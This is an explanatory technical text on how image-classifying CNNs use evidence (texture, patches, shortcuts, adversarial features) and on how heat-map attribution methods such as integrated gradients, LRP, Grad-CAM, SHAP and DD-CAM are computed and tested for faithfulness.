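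The evidence a network relies on also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. The networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those for medical images depended more on colour, although results varied between collections and the chest X-rays were greyscale. The networks for satellite and aerial images were the most sensitive to texture, perhaps because fields and housing estates have distinctive patterns but no typical outline. Findings about networks trained on ImageNet may therefore apply poorly to a network that classifies moles.

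### Evidence from small patches

The CNN that recognised tench by fingers was a BagNet. Brendel and Bethge made it by changing a ResNet-50 so that each value in its last feature maps depends on only a small square of the image. The network calculates a logit for every class from each square patch, then averages over all the patches. If an image had three patches, with "bicycle" logits of 6, 6 and 0, its overall bicycle logit would be 4, wherever those patches were. Brendel and Bethge remark that five unconnected wheels would give such a network better evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

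The BagNet ranked the correct label among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet images with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and for 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on this measure in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. Most ImageNet images can therefore be classified without information about how the parts of an object fit together.

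Because the overall logit is an average over patches, each patch's contribution can be read off exactly. This makes the network interpretable by design down to the level of the patch, but the calculation inside each patch is as hard to follow as in any other CNN. Looking at the patches explains some puzzling mistakes. The BagNet recognised book jackets mainly by their lettering, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites that contained text. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like those of a green apple.

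None of this proves that ordinary CNNs also ignore arrangement, since a network may use information it doesn't need. Brendel and Bethge tested for this by masking several separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all at once. If a network only adds up local evidence, the joint effect on the logit must equal the sum of the separate effects. For VGG-16, the two were close when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when an algorithm scrambled the parts of the images. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 showed stronger interactions between distant parts, so they resemble a BagNet less. The scrambling algorithm doesn't work for them, so that comparison is incomplete.

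A large drop in accuracy on shuffled tiles does not show that a network combines shapes across the whole image, so ResNet50's drop is compatible with BagNet's success. A 6 by 6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into tiles about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch fits inside a tile at only 5 of 37 positions in each direction, or about 2% of positions overall. Almost every patch would contain a cut, so even a pure BagNet, which ignores how patches are arranged, could do badly on this test.

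### Shortcuts

The angler's fingers are a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property people want the network to recognise. If fingers are easier to detect than a tench's fins and predict the label equally well, nothing in the training loss favours the fins. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning, and they point to similar behaviour in animals and students.

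Ordinary testing seldom exposes a shortcut, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images. Suppose that 90% of tench photographs include an angler's fingers, and a network relies only on the fingers to identify the fish. It would score about 90% on tench in the test set but miss every tench photographed without fingers. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a common form of this failure, in which a network labels the same object differently in different surroundings. It adds that the problem persists when the collected images share a bias, such as similar backgrounds. Adding more anglers' photographs would therefore not help. A medical classifier may similarly learn marks that are specific to one hospital.

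Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task as well as the network. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that texture might be one, because it was sufficient for ImageNet and training did little to make the networks learn more. But coat texture helps distinguish some dog breeds, and a breeder would want a network to use it. People who see what evidence a network uses therefore still have to decide whether it is legitimate for the task.

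### Evidence that people cannot see

Some of the evidence that CNNs use is hard for people to see. Researchers discovered it through adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network give the wrong label. One method uses the gradient of the wrong class's logit to change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that logit. Each change can be too small to notice, but their effects on the logit add up. Other attacks use visible changes, such as marks on traffic signs.

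Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as flaws with no connection to the real differences between classes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that they exploit patterns that really do predict the label. In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

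average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change allowed to each image.

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose that, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, 10,000 particular pixels average half a level above normal in photographs of cats and half a level below in photographs of dogs. If each pixel also varies independently by about 20 levels, nobody could see the difference. But the sum of the 10,000 deviations from normal averages +5,000 for cats and −5,000 for dogs, and typically varies by only 2,000, so its sign identifies the animal correctly in about 99% of images. An adversary who darkens each pixel by one level moves the average for cats from +5,000 to −5,000. By contrast, a pointed ear that changes 400 pixels by 50 levels each produces a total change of 20,000, which the same adversary can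 shift by only 400.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each image, they chose a different class and altered the pixels slightly until an existing network assigned the image to that class. They then gave the image that class's label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images.

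"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tested whether networks can classify images using patterns that people don't notice. The study made tiny changes to training images so that a network mistook each one for a chosen target class, then labelled the images with those targets and trained a new network on them. The new network was tested on unaltered, correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It scored 63.3% when the targets had been chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible features would give wrong answers. The new network still scored 43.7%. This result is more convincing because, with random targets, a little information from the visible features can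 leak into the new labels. Reliance on these unnoticed patterns would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns from similar data.

Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small changes. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images was much harder to fool. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that it was also less accurate on natural images. This lower accuracy fits the claim that the missing features had been useful.

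The theory does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. But the mislabelled images still show that some invisible features are useful.

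When a network relies on patterns that people can't recognize, it is hard to explain its decisions in a way that is both faithful and easy to understand. If it labels a photograph "cat" partly because of a faint pattern over 10,000 pixels, an explanation that mentions only the ears leaves out some of the evidence, but one that includes the pattern will mean nothing to most people. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a better explanation method cannot solve this problem, and that training has to discourage networks from using such features.

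### Can people guess the machine's label?

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned whether adversarial images are as hard for people to understand as researchers had supposed. In eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online, most participants had to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. The first experiment used 48 patterns that looked meaningless but that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. People chose between the machine's label and a random alternative, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

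People might have done this by matching colours, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. The next experiment therefore asked them to pick between the machine's first- and second-ranked labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and 91% of participants still tended to prefer the first. When people had to choose from all 48 labels, the machine's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. They also did better than chance with altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and three-dimensional models with misleading surface textures.

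These results show that many adversarial images bear some visible resemblance to the class the network chose. Zhou and Firestone compare them to a cloud that looks like a dog without anyone believing it is one. A classifier cannot distinguish between looking like a dog and being one, because it has to pick a label from its list. However, participants in these experiments also had to choose from given labels, and Zhou and Firestone think they probably would not have recognised most of the images without them.

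Zhou and Firestone's findings conflict less with those of Ilyas and colleagues than they first appear to, because the two studies used different images. Zhou and Firestone chose attacks that leave visible marks. They did not test tiny changes spread over every pixel, like those in Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled training set. They doubt that people could decipher such changes, but suggest that the reason may be the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks classify objects. Either way, someone trying to explain a prediction faces the same difficulty, because the network can use differences in brightness that the person cannot see.

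## How are heat maps of the important pixels computed?

A heat map scores every part of a photograph for its importance to the network's output, usually the logit of the predicted class, and so extends the experiment of painting out the kingfisher's river or bill. Software often lays the scores over the photograph, with red for evidence in favour of the class and blue for evidence against it. Researchers compute the scores in four main ways: they take gradients, weight the feature maps of a late layer, rerun the network on altered images, or build a network whose own arithmetic divides each logit among the pixels. Two correct maps of the same prediction can disagree because their scores measure different things.

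### Plain gradients and integrated gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A CNN is not linear, but close to any particular image I₀ it behaves approximately as if it were:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

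Backpropagation computes every value in w at once, so a map needs only one backward pass. A colour image has three gradients per pixel, one per colour channel, and the map keeps the largest absolute value. A pixel with gradients of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 therefore scores 0.3, and the map no longer shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score.

These maps contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, although they had trained their network only on image labels. With five guesses per image, they were wrong on 46.4% of images. The winning entry, which was trained with more than labels, was wrong on 29.9%.

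A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which is different from how much that input contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that grow to 1.05 and 10 times their value. An extra dollar would return more in the second, which has the larger gradient. But if an investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions, and many methods do the same with pixels.

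The product of gradient and input fails where the output has levelled off. For example, a ReLU network can compute f(x) = min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1, and a slight change in x leaves it at 1, so the gradient is 0. Multiplying by the input still gives 0, although setting x to 0 would have lowered the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, in a photograph with plenty of evidence for "cat", the gradients could be small at the pixels that produced the label.

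Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a repair. The user chooses a baseline image x′, often a black one, and the computer brightens it in a straight line towards the real image x, taking gradients along the way:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For f(x) = min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the difference between f(2) and f(0). In general, the pixels' scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

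In practice the computer replaces the integral with a sum. In the example, five equal steps would give 0.8, because the gradient is 1 at x = 0.4 and 0.8 but 0 at 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Using 25 steps would give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They recommend checking the sum against the difference in outputs and adding steps if the two don't match.

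The choice of baseline is harder to check. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 for any black pixel, so a cat's black fur scores 0 even if the network relies on it heavily. Sundararajan and colleagues say that a baseline should contain no signal and give a network output near zero, and that a black image meets both conditions. They mention random noise as an alternative, but expect black to give cleaner pictures of edges.

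Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, dispute that a black image is neutral. When they fed one to DETR, a network that finds and labels objects, it still produced boxes and class scores. The formula still holds, because the pixel scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline, whatever the baseline's output is. But if the network gives a black image a "cat" score of 0.3 and the photograph 0.9, the map accounts for only the 0.6 difference, not the whole 0.9. Cui and Fan also criticise plain gradient methods for having no stated baseline.

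### Other rules for the backward pass

Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through each ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient through if the ReLU's input was positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) added the condition that the gradient arriving from the layer above must also be positive. This blocks signals from units that decrease the output and makes the heat maps much sharper.

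The two-unit network used earlier to show why weights are hard to read also shows the cost of this rule:

```
h1 = ReLU(x + y − 4)
h2 = ReLU(y − x)
logit = 3·h1 − 2·h2
```

At x = 1 and y = 5, h1 is 2, h2 is 4 and the logit is −2. The true gradients of the logit are 5 for x and 1 for y. Guided backpropagation blocks the gradient of −2 that arrives at h2, so both pixels score 3 and the map no longer reflects h2, the unit that made the logit negative. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient.

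Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, passes back shares of the logit instead of gradients. Its simplest rule divides a unit's relevance r among its inputs in proportion to what each one added to the unit:

rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ) · rⱼ

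Here zᵢⱼ is the value of input i times its weight into unit j, k runs over all the inputs of unit j, and bⱼ is the unit's constant. A tiny number, ε, added to the denominator prevents division by zero.

In the example, h1 contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the logit and h2 contributes −2 × 4 = −8. The input to h1 was 1 + 5 − 4 = 2, so x gets 1/2 of the 6, which is 3, y gets 5/2 of it, which is 15, and the constant gets −4/2 of it, which is −12. The −8 from h2 divides into 2 for x and −10 for y. Each pixel's total is 5, and adding the constant's −12 gives −2, the logit.

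Multiplying the gradients, 5 and 1, by the pixels, 1 and 5, also gives 5 and 5. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree, apart from the effect of ε, when a network's only nonlinearity is ReLU. But people who use LRP often combine several rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the rule with ε only for the last, fully connected layer. For the convolutional layers, it uses a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, so the proof does not apply to its maps.

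Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output. For example, they compare ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both give 1. If LRP assigns no score to the constants, the pixels' scores add up to the output, but they are 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. If LRP also assigns scores to the constants, the pixels' scores are 3 and −1 for both networks, but they no longer add up to the output. Integrated gradients avoid this choice because they depend only on the function the network computes.

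### Class activation maps

Maps of individual pixels are often speckled and hard to read. Class activation mapping, or CAM, works with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead. Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), for networks that average each of those feature maps into one number before a final linear layer. If fₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, N is the number of positions and wₖ is the class's weight for that map, the logit (apart from any constant) is

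S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵢⱼ fₖ(i, j)

Changing the order of the sums gives

S = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(i, j)]

The expression in square brackets is the class activation map. It has one value for each position, and the logit is exactly the average of those values. *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same derivation.

CAM needs this particular ending, which VGG-16 and many other CNNs lack. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the weights with average gradients, which any CNN can provide:

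αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂fₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · fₖ(i, j))

In a network that does average its feature maps, raising one value of fₖ by 1 raises the logit by wₖ/N. This gradient is the same at every position, so αₖ is also wₖ/N. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map is therefore CAM's divided by N, and the two look identical once software has rescaled them for display. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, in which case even the constant disappears.)

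Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 values, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2:

```
map 1     map 2     weighted sum     after ReLU
2  0      0  3       1.0  -0.6       1.0  0
0  1      1  0      -0.2   0.5       0    0.5
```

The weighted sum averages 0.175, which is the logit. After the ReLU, the map shows strong evidence at the top left and some at the bottom right. The top-right corner, which contains the strongest evidence against the class, looks the same as a corner where neither unit responded. The values after the ReLU average 0.375, more than twice the logit, so the map overstates the net evidence for the class.

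The map is also coarse. For an image 224 pixels on each side, the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have only 7 by 7 values, so each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Software enlarges the map by interpolation, which produces smooth blobs but adds no detail. Each value depends on an area far larger than its square, so a bright spot over a cat's ear may be partly due to the rest of the head.

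Another limitation is that a map for one class doesn't show why the network preferred that class to another. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, but a map for "cat" may be bright over an animal's fur even if the fur adds just as much to the "dog" logit. Subtracting the "dog" class activation map from the "cat" one, before any ReLU, cancels out the fur. The values in the resulting map average to the difference between the two logits.

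For networks with more layers after the last feature maps, Grad-CAM loses this exact link to the logit. Its weights then measure only the effect of small changes to the current image, so, like plain gradients, they can vanish where the output has levelled off.

### Hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods need no gradients. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered one part of an image at a time and recorded the classifier's output. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 625 runs of the network, and covering each pixel separately would take 50,176. Ancona and colleagues report that some perturbation methods take hours per image.

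The size of the square also changes the result, because an image may contain more evidence than is needed to produce the network's output. Suppose the output is min(a + b, 1), where a and b are 1 if the cat's left and right ears are visible and 0 if not. Hiding either ear leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. A square large enough to cover both would lower the output to 0. Integrated gradients would give each ear a score of 0.5.

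RISE, LIME and SHAP hide many combinations of regions instead of one region at a time. To compare them, suppose a network gives a photograph these probabilities of "kingfisher":

| Visible | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bird and river | 0.9 |
| Bird only | 0.6 |
| River only | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Occlusion would score the bird at 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the river at 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

RISE, which Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko published in 2018, applies thousands of random masks to the image and gives each pixel the network's average output over the masks that leave it visible. Here the bird would score (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75 and the river (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. A pixel the network ignores would still score about 0.475, the average of all four outputs, so only the differences within a map are informative.

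LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and hides random sets of patches. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs and uses the coefficients as the patches' scores. If the four images above have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.55 for the bird and 0.25 for the river. LIME normally gives more weight to images that resemble the original, which would move these scores slightly towards those of occlusion.

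SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that region appears, taken over every order in which the regions could appear. The bird adds 0.5 if it appears first and 0.6 if it appears after the river, so it scores 0.55. The river adds 0.2 or 0.3, so it scores 0.25. The scores sum to 0.8, the difference between the model's output with both regions visible and with neither. They match LIME's here because there are only two regions and all the images count equally.

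Fifty regions would give more than a quadrillion combinations, so SHAP has to sample them. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that if every pixel of a 100 by 100 image counts as a region, even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while their own method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

All these methods replace a hidden region with something else. A grey patch removes a kingfisher's colour but hardly changes that of a grey pigeon. Blurring removes detail but keeps colour, so it would underrate a region that matters for its colour. A black square adds four sharp edges. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. This applies particularly to LIME and SHAP, which may hide most of an image at once.

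### The smallest set of units that keeps the label

In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) apply perturbation inside the network. They switch off units of the last convolutional layer by setting their feature maps to zero, and look for a small set of units that preserves the predicted label on its own. They argue that zero is a natural replacement for a feature map because it means that the unit detected nothing. But a layer with nearly every unit at zero may be as far from what the network handled in training as a mostly black photograph is, so the problem of what to put in place of the missing part remains.

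The search uses delta debugging, which programmers use to cut an input that crashes a program down to the parts that cause the crash. Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight units, of which only units 2 and 4 are necessary. The computer switches off units 1 to 4, and the label changes, so it restores them. It switches off units 5 to 8, and the label stays the same, so it discards them. Switching off either half of the remaining four changes the label, so it tries single units and discards unit 1, then unit 3. Switching off either unit 2 or unit 4 changes the label, so the search stops.

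The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one unit from it changes the label, but it may not be the smallest set that preserves the label. For example, if units 1 and 2 together preserve the label and unit 3 does so alone, the search might return units 1 and 2. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of units.

For networks such as ResNet-50, whose units contribute to the logits independently, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each unit only once. They say this version gives the same guarantee, but the following example suggests it does not. Suppose three units contribute 1, 0.5 and −1.1 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 0.4. Removing either of the first two would make the lead negative, so the shortcut keeps both. Removing the third raises the lead to 1.5, so the shortcut removes it. The 0.5 unit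 is now unnecessary, because the first unit alone gives a lead of 1, but the shortcut does not test it again.

Once it has a set, DD-CAM weights each unit by how much the logit falls when that unit is removed, adds up the weighted feature maps and enlarges the result, as CAM does. Khadka and colleagues compared it with seven related methods on 2,000 ImageNet images and report that it did best in 15 of 18 comparisons, though some margins were small. For CNNs with a single linear layer at the end, it scored 0.809 on a combined measure that also rewards compact maps, compared with 0.801 for Grad-CAM, and took about 64 times as long. On 1,000 chest X-rays, its maps overlapped most with boxes drawn by radiologists, with an average intersection over union of 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the next best method. This overlap measures agreement with doctors rather than faithfulness.

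DD-CAM preserves only the predicted label. If the probability of "kingfisher" drops from 0.95 to 0.3 but is still the highest, the set of units still counts as sufficient. The map may therefore omit most of the evidence that made the network confident, as well as any units that counted against the label.

### Networks that produce their own map

Another approach is to design the network so that each logit is an exact sum of contributions from parts of the image. In BagNet, the parts are patches. In a network that averages its last feature maps, they are the cells of its class activation map. In B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced in 2022, they are individual pixels.

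A B-cos unit first scales its weights w to length 1. It then multiplies the usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

output = (w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, the weighted sum stays the same if the input points in the same direction as the weights, and shrinks for other inputs. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) points in the same direction as w and gives an output of 5. The input (5, 0) has the same length, but the cosine of its angle with w is 0.6, so its weighted sum of 3 is multiplied by 0.6 to give 1.8. A unit can therefore produce a large output only if its weights resemble its input, and training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

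For any one image, the cosine is a fixed number, so each unit acts as a linear unit with rescaled weights. Without added constants, a stack of such units reduces to a single list of weights for each class. Multiplying each weight by its pixel gives contributions that add up exactly to the class's logit. For the input (3, 4), the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2.

Gradients multiplied by inputs also add up exactly to the logit in a ReLU network without bias terms, but B-cos weights have to resemble the image, which makes the maps much easier to recognise. B-cos also gives each pixel six values (its red, green and blue brightness, and one minus each of these) so that black pixels can contribute too. Böhle and colleagues reported accuracy on ImageNet similar to that of ordinary networks. However, the method requires a network of this design, so users cannot apply it to an ordinary CNN without modifying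 the network.

The contributions add up exactly to the output, but they do not show how the output would change if a pixel were missing. Removing the second pixel in the example leaves (3, 0), for which the output is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. The output falls by 3.92 rather than by the pixel's contribution of 3.2, because removing the pixel also changes the cosine. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to test built-in explanations in the same way as post-hoc ones therefore applies here.

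### What the scores mean

The two-unit network shows how far the methods can diverge. For x = 1 and y = 5, with 0 as the baseline or replacement value, they give these scores:

| Method | x | y | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, with its sign | 5 | 1 | Change in the logit per small rise in the pixel |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 3 | No exact meaning as a change in the logit |
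| LRP, simplest rule | 5 | 5 | Share of the logit, with −12 left for the constant |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −5 | Share of the change from the baseline when all pixels brighten together |
| Occlusion | 5 | −2 | Fall in the logit when only this pixel goes to 0 |
| SHAP | 2.5 | −4.5 | Average change when the pixel appears, over all orders |

LRP and integrated gradients give y opposite scores, and both calculations are correct. Making y slightly brighter would raise the logit, because h1 is already active. But for most of the way from the baseline to the image, h1 is off and y feeds only h2, which lowers the logit. Whether y counted for the class therefore depends on what the image is compared with.

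CAM and DD-CAM cannot appear in the table because they score different things. A CAM value is the contribution of a position in the last layer, where each value combines information from many pixels. DD-CAM identifies units that are enough to keep the label, and its map shows where those units were active.

Choosing a comparison does not remove every disagreement. Ancona and colleagues prove that, unless a network behaves linearly, none of the methods they analysed can give scores that match the effect of removing each possible group of pixels, because one number per pixel cannot describe how pixels act in combination. In the table, the occlusion scores sum to 3, which implies that setting both pixels to 0 would lower the logit by 3, but doing so raises it by 2, from −2 to 0.

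Ancona and colleagues observed the same problem in a CNN that classified handwritten digits. For each method, they removed pixels from an image of a zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Removing the pixels chosen by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those chosen by integrated gradients changed it more. They conclude that occlusion is better at finding the few pixels that matter most individually, and integrated gradients at capturing the effect of many pixels together. Plain gradients are suited to finding the small changes that would most alter the output, as in adversarial attacks.

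## Do heat maps show what the network used, and do they help people?

Researchers can't directly check which pixels a trained network used, so they test the faithfulness of heat maps indirectly. They damage the network and see whether the map changes, or they remove the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the network's output changes. Finding out whether a map helps anyone requires separate experiments with people.

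### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that, at a minimum, a heat map should change if the network loses what it learned in training. They took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back in 17 steps. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image and measured how similar it was to the original map. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

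They also shuffled the labels of the digits and clothing, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation produced different maps, but they still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

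Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. For example, four pixels from a white digit on a black background might have brightness 0, 0, 9 and 9. Multiplying them by gradients of 0.2, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 gives scores of 0, 0, 2.7 and 3.6. Random gradients of −0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5 give 0, 0, −2.7 and 4.5. A heat map showing only the size of each score would show the digit both times, even though one score changed sign. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. The bird in their example image stayed visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, but the ranking of the signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

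"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the methods that failed its tests with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any network, and found the pictures strikingly similar. A possible explanation comes from a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the outline shows up even if the filter is random. A viewer who expects the network to use the bird in a photo may then take the bird's outline as confirmation.

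Passing these tests proves little. A method that converted the weights into random speckle would pass, because new weights would give new speckle.

### A reply about the choice of images

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that failing the weight test may also prove little. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond most strongly there, so the two maps can match even when the method works correctly. Many ImageNet photographs similarly show one centred object.

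They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map had to leave something out. In one, they deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. They also placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the picture that belonged to a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For the paired pictures, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both halves. Plain gradients did equally well, so these results are no reason to prefer guided backpropagation.

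Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is narrower than the original study's, since they examined only two methods, did not repeat the label test, and rely on example maps that readers judge by eye. But it is hard to explain why a map would highlight the espresso and not the baboon unless the map depends on training. The two papers are compatible. Guided backpropagation can reflect what a network learned to ignore, but on an ordinary photograph of one object it produces much the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one, and a user cannot tell which case applies. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a map that is independent of the network, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to choose among the remaining methods.

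### Removing the pixels with the highest scores

Deletion tests check a heat map's ranking of the pixels. They remove the highest-scoring pixels first and plot the falling probability of the predicted class. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the random-mask method described earlier, proposed summarising the curve by the area under it. A small area means that the probability fell quickly, which suggests that the map put the right pixels first. Insertion tests start from an empty or blurred image and add the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is better.

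The kingfisher photograph used earlier shows the calculation. Its probability was 0.9 with bird and river visible, 0.6 with the bird alone, 0.3 with the river alone and 0.1 with neither. Suppose each covers half the image and the curve runs straight between these points:

| Map ranks first | Probabilities during deletion | Deletion area | Probabilities during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
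| Bird | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.55 |
| River | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.40 |

Both measures give a better score to the map that ranks the bird first. But deletion shares a weakness with the perturbation methods. The probability may fall only because the network was not trained on half-deleted photographs. If the test replaces pixels with black, a method that uses a black baseline also has an advantage.

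*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a way to avoid the problem of unfamiliar images, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from every image, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that useful information has gone. Training takes a lot of computation, and the authors repeat it five times for each method and each level of removal to average out chance differences.

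Some popular methods do badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10. Removing the pixels selected by integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Removing those selected by Grad-CAM lowered it sooner.

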